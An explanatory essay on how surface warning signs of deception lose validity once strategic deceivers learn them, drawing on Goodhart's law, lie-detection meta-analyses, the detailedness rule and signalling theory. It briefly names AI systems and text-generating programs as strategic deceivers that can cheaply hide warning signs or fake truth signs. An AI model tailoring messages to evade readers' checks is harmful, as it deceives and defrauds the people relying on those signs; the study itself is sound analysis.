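# Warning Signs of Deception and Deceivers Who Learn Them

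## How can a warning sign of deception stop working?

Deception is trying to make someone believe something the deceiver does not believe. People have long looked for signs of it in how a speaker behaves or how a message reads, and much of the advice from teachers and police trainers is a list of such signs. Psychologists test the signs by collecting lies and truths and counting how often each sign appears in both. The results come from the liars studied and may not apply to a liar who has read the list.

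Suppose a reader has learned that deceptive arguments sound overconfident, cite vague sources and stir emotion. The reader then comes across an article recommending a pension fund, whose writer knows that the fund is close to insolvency. The article is calm, concedes that returns may disappoint in some years, and cites an audited report by page number. The report is real, but the writer chose one from two years ago and left out the one that followed. The article shows none of the warning signs, so a reader who relies on them may well trust it more than a reader who never learned them.

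A *warning sign* is a surface feature of a message or speaker, such as overconfidence, vague sources or emotional language, that people learn to treat as evidence of deception. A *truth sign* is a surface feature, such as rich detail, that people learn to treat as evidence of honesty. The *validity* of a warning sign is the percentage of deceptive messages that contain it minus the percentage of honest messages that do. For a truth sign, the subtraction is reversed. If overconfident wording appears in 60% of deceptive messages and 30% of honest ones, its validity as a warning sign is 30 percentage points.

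The pension writer is a *strategic deceiver*, a person or AI system that adjusts its message to what the audience looks for. Toning down the claims was *hiding*, which removes a warning sign, and adding the page number was *faking*, which adds a truth sign. The page number was correct, but faking does not require a false statement.

Deceivers who hide a warning sign can make it useless or even misleading. If honest writers use overconfident wording in 30% of their messages and deceivers reduce their own use from 60% to 30%, the wording no longer helps a reader tell them apart. If deceivers reduce it to 10% while honest writers stay at 30%, overconfidence becomes a sign of honesty, and a reader who still treats it as a sign of deception does worse than one who ignores it.

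### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, which comes from monetary policy, says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart described its origin in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began using a measure of the money supply as a target. Each country chose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some weakening was expected after the oil shock and the property bust, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control.

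Goodhart describes his law as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, so "law" is too strong a word. Still, it contains a useful comparison. Many relationships weakened in those years, and the targeted ones weakened most. Researchers could test warning signs the same way, by checking whether the signs that teachers publicise lose validity faster than the signs nobody mentions.

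The best-known wording came later. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the audit of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the examination grade, which separates students less and less well as everyone comes to expect a good one.

That sentence is too broad if taken literally. As Davies points out in *goodhart as epistemologist*, a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and this doesn't make its reading less accurate. The problem arises when the target is a proxy, a stand-in for something that nobody can observe directly. A warning sign of deception is always a proxy, because the reader wants to know what the writer believes but can see only the writing.

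### Decay with and without an opponent

Proxies often fail even when nobody is trying to break them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four forms, and only the adversarial form needs an opponent.

In the regressional form, the proxy is the true goal plus noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks lucky noise. This may have happened to the central banks, because they chose the money measure with the best record, and part of a best record is usually luck. In the extremal form, a relationship learned in ordinary conditions fails in unusual ones, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for. In the causal form, the person using the measure disturbs the thing measured. For example, a builder who fills a windy site with windmills slows the wind there.

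Warning signs can also weaken without anyone trying to defeat them. If word processors began to insert references automatically, honest and dishonest writers alike would cite more precisely, and vague sourcing would be a much less valid sign of deception.

The adversarial form involves a second party who has different goals, knows what the measure is, and acts on that knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of it. A regulator, meaning whoever relies on the measure, uses

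M_R = G_R + X

where G_R is what the regulator really wants and X is whatever else pushes the measure up. An agent who has seen this measure then selects cases by

M_A = G_A × X

where G_A is the agent's own goal. Over the full range of cases, selecting on M_A need not advance the agent's goal at all. Among cases with high X it does, and high-X cases are exactly what the regulator's own selection brings in.

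In the pension example, the regulator is the reader, who trusts the messages that look most honest. G_R is honesty, and X is polish, meaning the modest phrasing, the page number and the level tone. The deceiver polishes the messages that serve the deceiver's ends, so the more weight the reader puts on polish, the more of those messages the reader trusts.

This calls for a different response from the reader. A sign that drifts with no opponent may drift either way, and researchers who measure it again every few years can keep up. An opponent pushes towards whatever the reader rewards, and can push again after the reader changes the list. (Whether a deceiver will go to the trouble depends on what it costs and what it gains.)

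Manipulation by an opponent is also harder to detect in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that adversaries will not want to manipulate a measure until testing is over. A sign can therefore do well in every study and then fail in use, because the liars in the studies had no reason yet to hide it.

### Telling lies from truths, and merely doubting more

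The *base rate* is the share of all messages that are deceptive. If 50 of the 1,000 messages that somebody receives in a month are deceptive, the base rate is 5%. People tend to underestimate how much this matters. The sign from earlier appears in 60% of deceptive messages and 30% of honest ones, so a reader who flags every message that carries it will flag 30 deceptive messages and 285 honest ones. Even before any deceiver hides the sign, fewer than one in ten of those flags is correct.

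*Discrimination* is the ability to tell deceptive messages from honest ones. *Response bias* is a general tendency to judge messages true or to judge them false. Studies of lessons in spotting deception reach wrong conclusions when they confuse the two. In an invented example, students judge 100 deceptive and 100 honest messages. Before a lesson, they reject 50 of the deceptive messages and 30 of the honest ones. After it, they reject 70 and 50. If the teacher reports only the deceptive messages, the lesson looks like a success, but the students also reject 20 more honest messages. They judge 120 of the 200 messages correctly both before and after the lesson, so they have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

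Signal detection theory quantifies this. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng recommend its two standard indices in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*. The first, d′, measures discrimination and equals z(share of honest messages accepted) − z(share of deceptive messages accepted), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For the students, d′ is 0.52 both before the lesson, z(0.70) − z(0.50), and after it, z(0.50) − z(0.30). The second index, c, measures reluctance to accept any message and equals minus the average of the same two z values. It rises from −0.26 to +0.26, so the lesson makes the students more reluctant to accept messages without improving their discrimination.

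At a realistic base rate, such a lesson does harm. Among the 1,000 messages, 50 of which are deceptive, the students would now reject 10 more deceptive messages and 190 more honest ones. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) make the same point about false news in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. True content is far more common than false content, so an intervention that lowers belief in both equally can do more harm than good. They want researchers to show people a mix of true and false items and to judge a lesson mainly by the gap between the two ratings. They acknowledge that how much weight to give each rating is a choice. Where accepting one lie would be ruinous, as with a request to transfer a company's savings, extra suspicion may be worthwhile even though it doesn't make people better at telling deceptive messages from honest ones.

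*Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a synthesis covering 24,483 judges without special training or aids, found that people correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. They therefore called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, which shows eight percentage points of discrimination and a tendency towards belief.

Training can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling lies from truth. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, found that training and prior experience had no effect on discrimination but were associated with a greater tendency to answer "deceit". Their 49 investigators, who were tested on taped interviews, reported their own training in a questionnaire, so suspicious officers may have sought out more of it. A similar pattern appears with *inoculation*, which means teaching people manipulation techniques in advance, with weakened examples,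 to help them resist manipulation later. Gawronski and colleagues cite a reanalysis of inoculation games in which players accepted less misinformation because they had become warier of everything, including true items.

Many signs, such as the amount of detail in an account, vary by degree, so researchers compare averages for liars and truth tellers. *Cohen's d* is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, with 0 meaning no difference. If honest accounts contain 25 details on average, deceptive ones contain 20, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. Psychologists conventionally call that a medium effect, though the term makes it sound more useful than it is. Palena and Caso (2021), in *Investigative Interviewing Research*, calculate that with an effect of this size, the scores of liars and truth tellers still overlap by about 80%, and a randomly chosen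 truth teller outscores a randomly chosen liar only 63.8% of the time.

That last figure is essentially the *AUC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen honest message scores as more honest than a randomly chosen deceptive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When both groups follow bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. A d of 0.5 gives an AUC of 0.64, and reaching 0.90 takes a d of about 1.8. The AUC depends neither on the base rate nor on how suspicious anyone is, so it measures discrimination alone. Because it ignores the base rate, a sign with a good AUC can still produce many false alarms when deceptive messages are rare.

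### Valid, usable, lasting

People who argue about whether a warning sign "works" often mean different things. One may mean that the sign is valid given how deceivers currently behave, and another that people who know the sign judge better. Even if both are true, the sign may not stay valid once deceivers also know it.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) uses four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, to compare the signs associated with lying to those associated with being judged a liar. The two sets largely match. The paper concludes that people rarely rely on the wrong signs, and that their accuracy is poor mainly because the signs themselves are weak. If so, giving people a better list of signs won't help much.

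A recent experiment found little benefit in knowing the verbal signs of deception. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people which of 17 verbal signs liars show more or less often, then had them judge true and invented accounts of bad experiences. The researchers counted a sign as diagnostic if more than 65% of earlier studies had found the expected difference, or if the effect was large enough, for instance a d of at least 0.5. On average, participants classified 5.5 of the 17 signs correctly. Those who knew more found true accounts slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for under 2% of the variation), but did not rate invented ones differently. When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", knowledge had no statistically significant link with accuracy on either kind of account.

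People rely on roughly the right signs of deception but do badly when asked to name them. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* offers the explanation that intuition about deception is more accurate than explicit knowledge. Bogaard and colleagues measured people's existing beliefs without teaching them anything, so a good lesson might do better than their correlations suggest.

The experiment by Bogaard and colleagues does not show whether the signs stay valid once liars learn them. The people who invented stories knew that others would judge the recordings, but their instructions did not include the 17 signs. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, study the same problem in prediction formulas. A forecaster fits a formula to unaltered data, and the people it will later score then alter their inputs, at a known cost to themselves. For some kinds of cost, the forecaster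 can correct for this by working out how people would alter their inputs in response to each candidate formula, then judging the formula on the altered inputs. The equivalent for a warning sign would be to measure its validity on liars who have already learned it.

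## How much do surface signs reveal before deceivers adapt?

A deceiver can spoil a sign only if it had some validity to begin with, and most signs that psychologists have tested had very little. *Cues to deception* (2003), the standard meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, gathered 1,338 estimates for 158 signs from 120 studies. Nearly three-quarters of the signs had no reliable relation to lying. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023), by Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, put the median effect for 88 of the signs at a d of 0.10. At that size, the scores of liars and truth tellers overlap by 96%, and the AUC is only 0.53.

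A few signs were more reliable. Liars gave fewer details than truth tellers, and their stories were somewhat less plausible and less logically ordered. Their pupils were wider and their voices higher. Fidgeting, blushing and looking away, which many people regard as typical of liars, were not reliably linked to lying.

People judging without help do about as badly as these figures would suggest. Across 206 documents, they classify 54% of messages correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. *Accuracy of deception judgments* places this margin at about the 60th percentile of pooled effects in social psychology, so it is not small by the field's standards. But it is too small to be of much use in deciding whether to believe a particular message. People who assess credibility for a living do no better than anyone else.

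### Wrong beliefs or weak signs?

One explanation for the poor results is that people look for the wrong things. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they can tell when someone is lying, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact. The other explanation is that the signs themselves are weak, as Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond concluded in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*.

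They compared the two explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgments based on imperfect clues, such as a doctor's estimate from symptoms of whether a patient has cancer. For each sign, the model uses two correlations, one with actual lying and one with being judged a liar. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Some of the pooled figures are below. A minus means that liars, or people judged to be liars, show less of the sign.

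| Sign | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Plausibility | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Ambivalence (the account seems at odds with itself) | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Nervousness | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Looking away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Seeming competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |

In most rows, people judge in the right direction but give the sign far too much weight. Looking away is the sign people name first when asked, but 30 other signs affect their judgments more. People are mistaken about the sign in the bottom row. They call those who seem incompetent liars more than almost anyone else, although the three studies that checked found practically no link between competence and honesty.

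Hartwig and Bond then considered several signs at once. In the lens model, the accuracy of people's judgments is the product of three numbers:

accuracy = (how well the signs predict lying) × (how well the signs predict people's judgments) × (how closely the two predictions match)

The pooled values are 0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93. If people weighted the signs perfectly, the last number would rise to 1, but accuracy would increase only from 0.21 to 0.23. In other fields where researchers have used the model, the signs predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.36 for lying. If signs of lying were that good and people used them as they do now, accuracy would be 0.47. Weak signs therefore reduce accuracy far more than wrong beliefs about the signs do.

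The 0.93 deserves some caution, because Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers. That assumes that whatever the signs leave unexplained about lying is unrelated to whatever they leave unexplained about people's judgments. When they replace that assumption with values typical of other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. The signs' power to predict lying is still the smallest of the three numbers. Beliefs do make some difference, though. Across 22 sets of speakers, judges were more accurate when the signs they relied on were closer to the signs that the liars actually gave.

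### Do liars already control the signs?

Signs may be weak partly because liars have been hiding them all along. In DePaulo's self-presentation account, liars and truth tellers face much the same task, since both want to be believed and work at making a good impression. Most people also have plenty of practice at lying, because small lies are common. In Interpersonal Deception Theory, which the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon proposed in 1996, a deceiver also watches the listener for suspicion during the conversation and adjusts to it.

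If these accounts are right, the median d of 0.10 is what remains after ordinary liars have hidden the signs they know about. Some of the evidence fits. Eye contact is the most widely known sign in the world and has no measurable validity, while wider pupils and a higher voice, which are hard to control, have some. But eye contact would look just as useless if lying had never affected it. In the meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, the signs were stronger when liars had more reason to succeed, which points the other way. Trying hard seems to make a speaker noticeably tense. This is less of a problem for writers, because they can revise a message until it reads well and readers can't see them.

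A popular belief may have changed how often liars make spontaneous corrections ("it was Tuesday, no, Wednesday"). About 60% of the people whom Bogaard and colleagues questioned thought that liars correct themselves more than truth tellers do. Earlier research found that truth tellers make more corrections, and Verschuere and colleagues found the same in a set of interviews with students (d = 0.63). Liars who share the popular belief have a reason to avoid corrections, while truth tellers, who expect to be believed, may not bother. If so, corrections are a sign of truthfulness because people believe they are a sign of lying. Another possible explanation is that somebody reciting an invented story has less to correct than somebody searching their memory.

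Laboratory experiments may also make lying too easy. Hartwig and Bond note that the liars in most experiments give a statement knowing that nobody will press them on particular points or produce evidence against them. Liars under real pressure might give more away.

### What training adds

Training people to detect lies helps a little. A meta-analysis of 30 training experiments found an overall gain of g = 0.33, where g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. The gain was 0.42 for recognising lies and 0.06, effectively nothing, for recognising truths. Because trainees got no worse at recognising truths, the training did more than add the kind of suspicion that Meissner and Kassin found among investigators.

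Some of the gain from training may have little to do with the signs taught. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which one group learned real signs of deception and another learned bogus ones, and both improved slightly. Taking a course may just make people pay more attention, and people who already use roughly the right signs have little to learn from its content.

Another approach is to have trained observers look for many weak signs together. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States introduced Screening Passengers by Observation Technique, which trained airport security staff to watch passengers for 92 signs. According to Verschuere and colleagues, it cost US$900 million, and such programmes have had limited success in improving deception detection.

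Combining many weak signs could work in theory. If 92 signs each had a d of 0.10 and were independent of one another, their sum would have a d of 0.10 × √92, or about 0.96, and an AUC of 0.75. In practice the signs overlap, since one nervous passenger may fidget, blink and stammer, and many of the signs have no validity. Hartwig and Bond examined 59 statistical predictions of lying that combined between 2 and 38 signs, and those that used more signs were no more accurate. The average correlation of 0.36 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, but this was for formulas applied to careful measurements. Security staff have to notice and weigh the signs while a queue moves past them.

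The meta-analysis of training found larger gains when trainers taught signs in what people say, such as the amount of detail, rather than in how they look or sound. Izotovas, Vrij and Strömwall (2020) tested this kind of lesson on 92 volunteers. The statements in the study came from people who had watched a video of a staged break-in and then either told the truth or lied about it, once immediately and again two weeks later. Interviewers had asked them to lay out the events along a timeline, which helps truth tellers remember more. With this method, truth tellers gave many more details than liars in the first interview (d between 1.08 and 1.47, depending on the type of detail).

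Each volunteer read both interviews with one person. Half of the volunteers first read a short note explaining that truth tellers usually give more details and forget some of them over two weeks, while liars report about the same amount each time. Of the 23 informed readers who saw a true account, 15 judged it correctly, compared with 11 of 23 uninformed readers. For false accounts, 12 of 23 were right in both groups. A difference of four readers could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect.

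It does show that readers may struggle to use a difference that trained coders can count. A volunteer who saw one person's account had no standard for how many details are a lot. The informed readers also used cues beyond those in the note. They said they had relied on the amount of detail, but when asked what else had influenced them, they most often mentioned hesitations.

Any benefit in this experiment was in judging true accounts, whereas training in general helped with judging lies. The weak association that Bogaard and colleagues found between knowing the signs and judging well was also confined to true accounts. They suggest this is because most of the well-supported verbal signs indicate truth. Someone who knows them can recognise a truthful account that fits the pattern, but honest accounts can lack detail too, so a lack of detail is weaker evidence of lying. In any case, their participants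 knew little about the signs. When asked about detail, 35% said that liars give less and 37% said that they give more.

### The detailedness rule

Verschuere and colleagues thought that people might judge statements better if they had fewer signs to consider. They cite an experiment in which people rated statements on 11 signs before giving a verdict. People correctly rated the true statements as more detailed, but their verdicts were no better than chance, perhaps because the other signs distracted them from the useful one. The proposed remedy is the *detailedness rule*, under which people ignore all other signs and judge a statement only by how detailed it is. Detail means descriptions of people, places, actions, objects and times, along with a general impression that the account is complete and concrete.

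They tested it in nine studies. In the table, plain numbers are effect sizes (d) for the difference between ratings of true and false statements, and percentages are the share of verdicts that were correct.

| Study | Judges | Statements | Judging by detail alone | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 students | Handwritten Dutch alibis | 0.89 (verifiable details only) | 0.10, any signs they liked |
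| 2 and 3 | 338 people online | The same alibis | 1.11 | 0.06, any signs they liked |
| 4 | 192 people online | German interview transcripts | 0.75 | 0.01, any signs they liked |
| 5 | 150 people online | Dutch alibis | 1.02 | 0.97, same rule, but told that the aim was to catch lies |
| 6 | 4 interviewers | 44 live interviews in English | 79% | None |
| 7 | 171 people, mostly students | 12 videos from Study 6 | 1.73 | 0.21, looking away |
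| 8 | 99 people online | Transcripts from Study 6 | 58.9% | 54.3%, four signs |
| 9 | 382 people online | Opening 30% of those transcripts | 66.4% | 59.1%, four signs |

The liars who gave the Dutch alibis had just carried out a mock theft of an exam, and they pretended to have spent the previous 15 minutes on campus as ordinary students. Truth tellers described what they had really done. In Study 4, everyone described going to a bus stop to look for a girl named Michelle, but only the truth tellers had done so. Study 1 used a narrower version of the rule, based on *verifiable details*, which someone else could check, such as a named witness or a card payment. Studies 2 and 3 tested both versions of the rule, which worked about equally well.

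The values of d in the table are large partly because they measure how consistently a judge's average rating for several true statements exceeded the same judge's average for several false ones, and averaging removes much of the noise that affects a verdict on a single statement. The AUC shows a more modest effect. It was about 0.72 for detail when the researchers averaged many people's ratings of each statement in Studies 2 and 3. When they applied the best cut-off from each study to the other, 65% and 67% of verdicts were correct, against 50% and 52% for people free to use any sign. This is a real improvement, and it took people about a minute per statement in Study 4.

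In Study 7, people who looked only at gaze learned almost nothing, which confirms that the choice of sign matters. Study 5 addresses the concern that people told to catch liars would fall back on their old beliefs about nervousness.

Study 6 comes closest to practical use. The interviewers scored each account for detail from 0 to 10 immediately after hearing it, and treated scores of 6 or more as truthful. They were right about 21 of 23 truth tellers and 14 of 21 liars. With so few people, the true rates could be quite different. Even if these rates are accurate, among 1,000 messages of which 5% were deceptive, the rule would flag 33 deceptive messages and 83 honest ones, so 29% of its flags would be correct.

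Studies 8 and 9 test most directly whether people should ignore the other signs. The comparison groups judged detail plus three other signs, and did worse than people who judged detail alone. But in Study 8 one of those signs, admitting to gaps in memory, had no validity in these transcripts. Study 9 replaced it with spontaneous corrections, which had some validity, but gave the cut-off of six for answering "truthful" only to people judging detail alone. In Study 9, they may have done better because of the cut-off rather than because they had fewer signs to consider.

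A replication with 549 people makes that explanation more likely. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, compared the same four signs with detail alone, both with and without the cut-off. Detail with the cut-off gave 67% correct verdicts and the four signs gave 64.2%. This was the same direction as in Study 9, but the advantage fell from seven percentage points to about three. Detail without the cut-off gave 62.4%, slightly worse than the four signs, so Study 8 did not replicate. They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data. It was nearly neutral for detail with the cut-off, favouring an advantage by 1.23 to 1, but favoured no advantage by about 17 to 1 for detail without it.

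Detail is therefore still useful, but the case for ignoring everything else is weak. Much of the benefit in Study 9 probably came from telling people how much detail is enough. That is harder to do for an email or a news article, because there is no obvious equivalent of a cut-off that suits ten-minute interviews about a walk across campus. Verschuere and colleagues limit their claim to accounts of past events by people willing and able to give specifics.

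Verschuere and colleagues report no liar who knew the detailedness rule, under which detail alone decides the verdict. The researchers did tell the liars in Study 6, whose interviews also supplied Studies 7 to 9, that someone would check whether their statements were verifiable. They offered the liars course credit for a credible account and gave them ten minutes to prepare, and the interviewer then asked for as much detail as possible. The people who wrote the Dutch alibis probably had a similar warning, since their statements came from a replication of an earlier experiment that used one. So these liars had good reason to add detail and still gave less than the truth tellers, which is mildly encouraging. But they had to invent it themselves in a few minutes, without coaching or a language model to rewrite the story. Verschuere and colleagues expect that liars with more at stake would be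 more likely to add detail.

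## When does it pay a deceiver to hide or fake a sign?

When deceivers adapt to a sign, the harm depends on whether readers notice the change. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Of 1,000 messages, 300 are deceptive. A warning sign, say overconfident wording, appears in 60% of the deceptive messages and 20% of the honest ones, so it flags 180 deceptive messages and 140 honest ones. Bayes' rule converts these frequencies into the probability that a flagged message is deceptive:

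P(deceptive | sign) = (0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

Of the 680 messages without the sign, 120 (18%) are deceptive. A reader who rejects every message with the sign and believes the rest judges 740 of the 1,000 messages correctly. A reader who believes every message judges 700 correctly, so the sign helps, though less than one might expect.

Now the deceivers learn the list and cut overconfident wording to 10% of their messages, while honest writers carry on as before. The sign flags 30 deceptive messages and the same 140 honest ones. Flagged messages are now less likely to be deceptive than unflagged ones, at 18% against 33%. A reader who still trusts unflagged messages believes 270 deceptive messages instead of 120, and is right about 590 messages overall, far fewer than someone who believes everything.

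Honest writers may drop the sign too, since they also want people to believe them. The table shows two versions of this.

| Situation | Sign in deceptive messages | Sign in honest messages | Flagged messages that are deceptive | Unflagged messages that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has adapted | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| Deceivers hide the sign | 10% | 20% | 18% | 33% |
| Honest writers halve their use | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
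| Honest writers nearly stop | 10% | 5% | 46% | 29% |

In the third row the sign carries no information, because 30% is the base rate. In the last row the sign again indicates deception, but it appears in only 30 of the 300 deceptive messages. This also harms honest writers. An engineer who is rightly certain that a bridge is unsafe now has to sound less certain than the evidence warrants.

Readers can adjust too. A reader who knows the figures in the second row would treat overconfident wording as mild evidence of honesty, and might check only the messages that lack it. Deceivers would then have a reason to sound overconfident again. If deceivers can change their wording without effort or loss, the two sides can stop adjusting only when looking at the sign no longer helps readers.

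Reliable checks can limit how common deception is. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models people who pose as members of another group, and targets who decide how hard to look for them. In equilibrium, the amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' own preferences. To see why this can happen, suppose a reliable check costs a reader £2 and believing a lie costs £40. Checking is worthwhile when more than 5% of messages are lies. Above that share everyone checks and deceivers give up, while below it nobody checks and deceivers return, so the share settles near 5%. If deceivers gain more from being believed, readers must check more often, but the share stays the same. The argument requires a check that works and deceivers who can do something else.

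### The condition for adapting

A deceiver gains by hiding or faking a sign when

gain from being believed × rise in the chance of being believed > cost of the change

Teaching a warning sign widely creates much of the incentive to hide or fake it. Suppose the writer of the misleading pension article earns £2,000 from each reader who invests, and is writing to one wealthy reader. If that reader has learned to distrust overconfident wording, toning it down might raise the chance of success from 10% to 15%. Those five percentage points are worth £100, more than the £60 at which the writer values the evening's work required. If only one in ten such readers has learned the sign, and the others don't care about the wording, the average rise is half a percentage point, worth £10, so the writer will leave the article alone.

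Hiding a sign takes work, and it can also make the deception less effective. Emotional language may persuade readers who haven't been taught to treat it as a warning sign, and a deceiver who gives it up loses some of them. Other signs are essential to the deception. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spam message with a link to malicious software. The spammer could remove the link to get past a filter, but the message would then no longer lead anyone to the software.

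Their paper models the same condition as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, Contestant, can then alter his features at a cost both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury is trying to classify him by his original features.

Hardt and colleagues' main example is a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. A school that knows how far parents will go can raise its standard to allow for this. If 100 books is the right standard, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to any family, the school can ask for 150. Families who own 100 will buy 50 more, but families who own 60 won't find it worthwhile to buy 90. When costs work like this, with each state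 having a price that doesn't depend on how a person reached it, Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the researchers' estimate of the costs was wrong.

Asking for more books means that families who really did own 100 now have to buy 50 that they don't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a rule harder to game also widens the gap between disadvantaged and advantaged groups in the burden of satisfying it. If readers responded to faked references by demanding twice as many, honest writers without access to a good library would suffer most.

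A teacher who writes a list of warning signs is in a worse position than Jury, because nobody knows the deceivers' costs precisely. Hardt and colleagues proved that even with known costs, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard when those costs can be arbitrary, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even finding a locally best rule is hard. The teacher can't rely on keeping the rule secret either. Hardt and colleagues point out that secrets leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts, and a lesson meant for the general public can't be secret.

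### Signs that only honest senders can afford

In their essay "Trust in Signs", the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta asked what would make a sign safe to rely on. Since people can judge honesty only by its signs, dishonest people have a motive to fake them. As Chandrasekharan (2002) summarises the argument, the question of whether to trust a person leads to the question of whether to trust the sign.

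Their answer comes from signalling theory, the part of game theory that studies how actions that take effort, resources or risk can convey information. A sign is secure if producing it is worthwhile for honest senders, given what they gain from being believed, but not for deceivers. A smile isn't secure, because a wicked uncle who wants to seem well-meaning can smile as easily as a benevolent one.

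*Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) derives the range of costs within which a sign separates honest traders from dishonest ones. In the model, an honest trader expects repeated business, and a dishonest one is better off cheating once and leaving. Suppose that nobody earns anything without trust, that cheating brings £100, and that each honest deal brings £30 with a 90% chance of another to follow. The honest trader expects £30 / (1 − 0.9) = £300 in total. A sign that costs between £100 and £300 separates the two, because only the honest trader comes out ahead after paying for it. A three-year guarantee on a used car works this way, since a dealer who knows the car is bad can't afford to give one.

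The more a deceiver stands to gain, the more a sign must cost to stay secure. If cheating brought £250, a sign costing £150 would no longer be secure. A sign that protects people in small purchases may therefore fail when someone is trying to steal their savings.

A sign can deter deceivers without burdening honest senders as heavily. Chandrasekharan gives the example, which he concedes is controversial, of a sparrow species whose black bib signals aggressiveness. Any bird could easily grow one, but other sparrows pick fights with the wearers and punish those that are weak. A police uniform is partly similar, since the penalty for misusing it is high. For a sign of this type, the deceiver's expected loss is the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty, so it is zero if nobody checks.

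Costly signs can also do harm where most people are honest. Przepiorka and Diekmann tested their model in Britain, Russia and Switzerland with games in which players could spend money to signal that they were trustworthy. This option did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions it lowered it. The researchers attributed this to the many players who behaved decently despite having a selfish reason to cheat. If people come to expect expensive proof of honesty, they may doubt honest people who see no need to supply it.

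Most of the signs on popular lists are like the smile. A level tone, a concession to the other side and a precise-looking reference take an honest writer little effort and a deceptive one little more. Detail is a partial exception. Someone lying about an afternoon has to invent details, while a truth teller only has to remember them. The liar must then keep them in mind in case someone asks again, and any of them could contradict another or what a witness knows. This effort and risk may be why liars in experiments still give less detail than truth tellers, even when they have a reason to give more.

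A program that generates text removes most of this effort. Telling it to sound less certain or to add twenty details takes seconds and works for any number of messages. It doesn't have to rely on memory as a nervous person does, because it can reread everything it has written and check for contradictions before anyone else sees the message. Suppose that rewriting a message for one recipient takes £5 worth of a person's time but costs a tenth of a penny with a program. If the change raises the chance of stealing £1,000 by one in 10,000, it is worth 10p per recipient, so it pays only when a program does the rewriting. The gap is smaller for a mass mailing, because a person can polish one template and send it to a million people. Automation therefore matters most for messages that somebody would otherwise have to tailor individually.

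Outside evidence can still contradict a lie. The bank will have no record of an invented card payment, however fluently a program describes it. But the deceiver risks being caught only if someone checks with the bank.

### Why it can help to rely on a sign less

Real costs seldom divide people so neatly that every honest sender can afford a sign and no deceiver can. Some people are simply better at gaming a sign than others, or more willing to. How much the sign reveals then depends partly on how heavily readers rely on it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, express this in one equation:

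x = η + mβγ

Here x is what the reader sees, such as how well sourced a message looks. Eta (η) is how it would look if nobody rewarded the appearance, which is what the reader wants to know. Gamma (γ) is the sender's ability or willingness to game the sign, m is how easy the sign is to manipulate, and beta (β) is the weight readers put on it. The faked part of the appearance is mβγ, so it doubles when β doubles.

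If γ were the same for everyone, readers could subtract the faked part and lose no information. Hennessy and Goodhart proposed that a forecaster can correct a formula by anticipating how people will alter their inputs, which works in roughly this situation. When γ varies, text that looks well sourced may come from a careful writer or a skilled faker, and readers can't tell which by subtracting.

Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which m is 1 and η and γ are unrelated and vary equally. The share of the variation in x that reflects η is then 1/(1 + β²). If the reader also corrects for the average amount of gaming, the average squared error in judging η is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The table shows the results for four values of the weight β.

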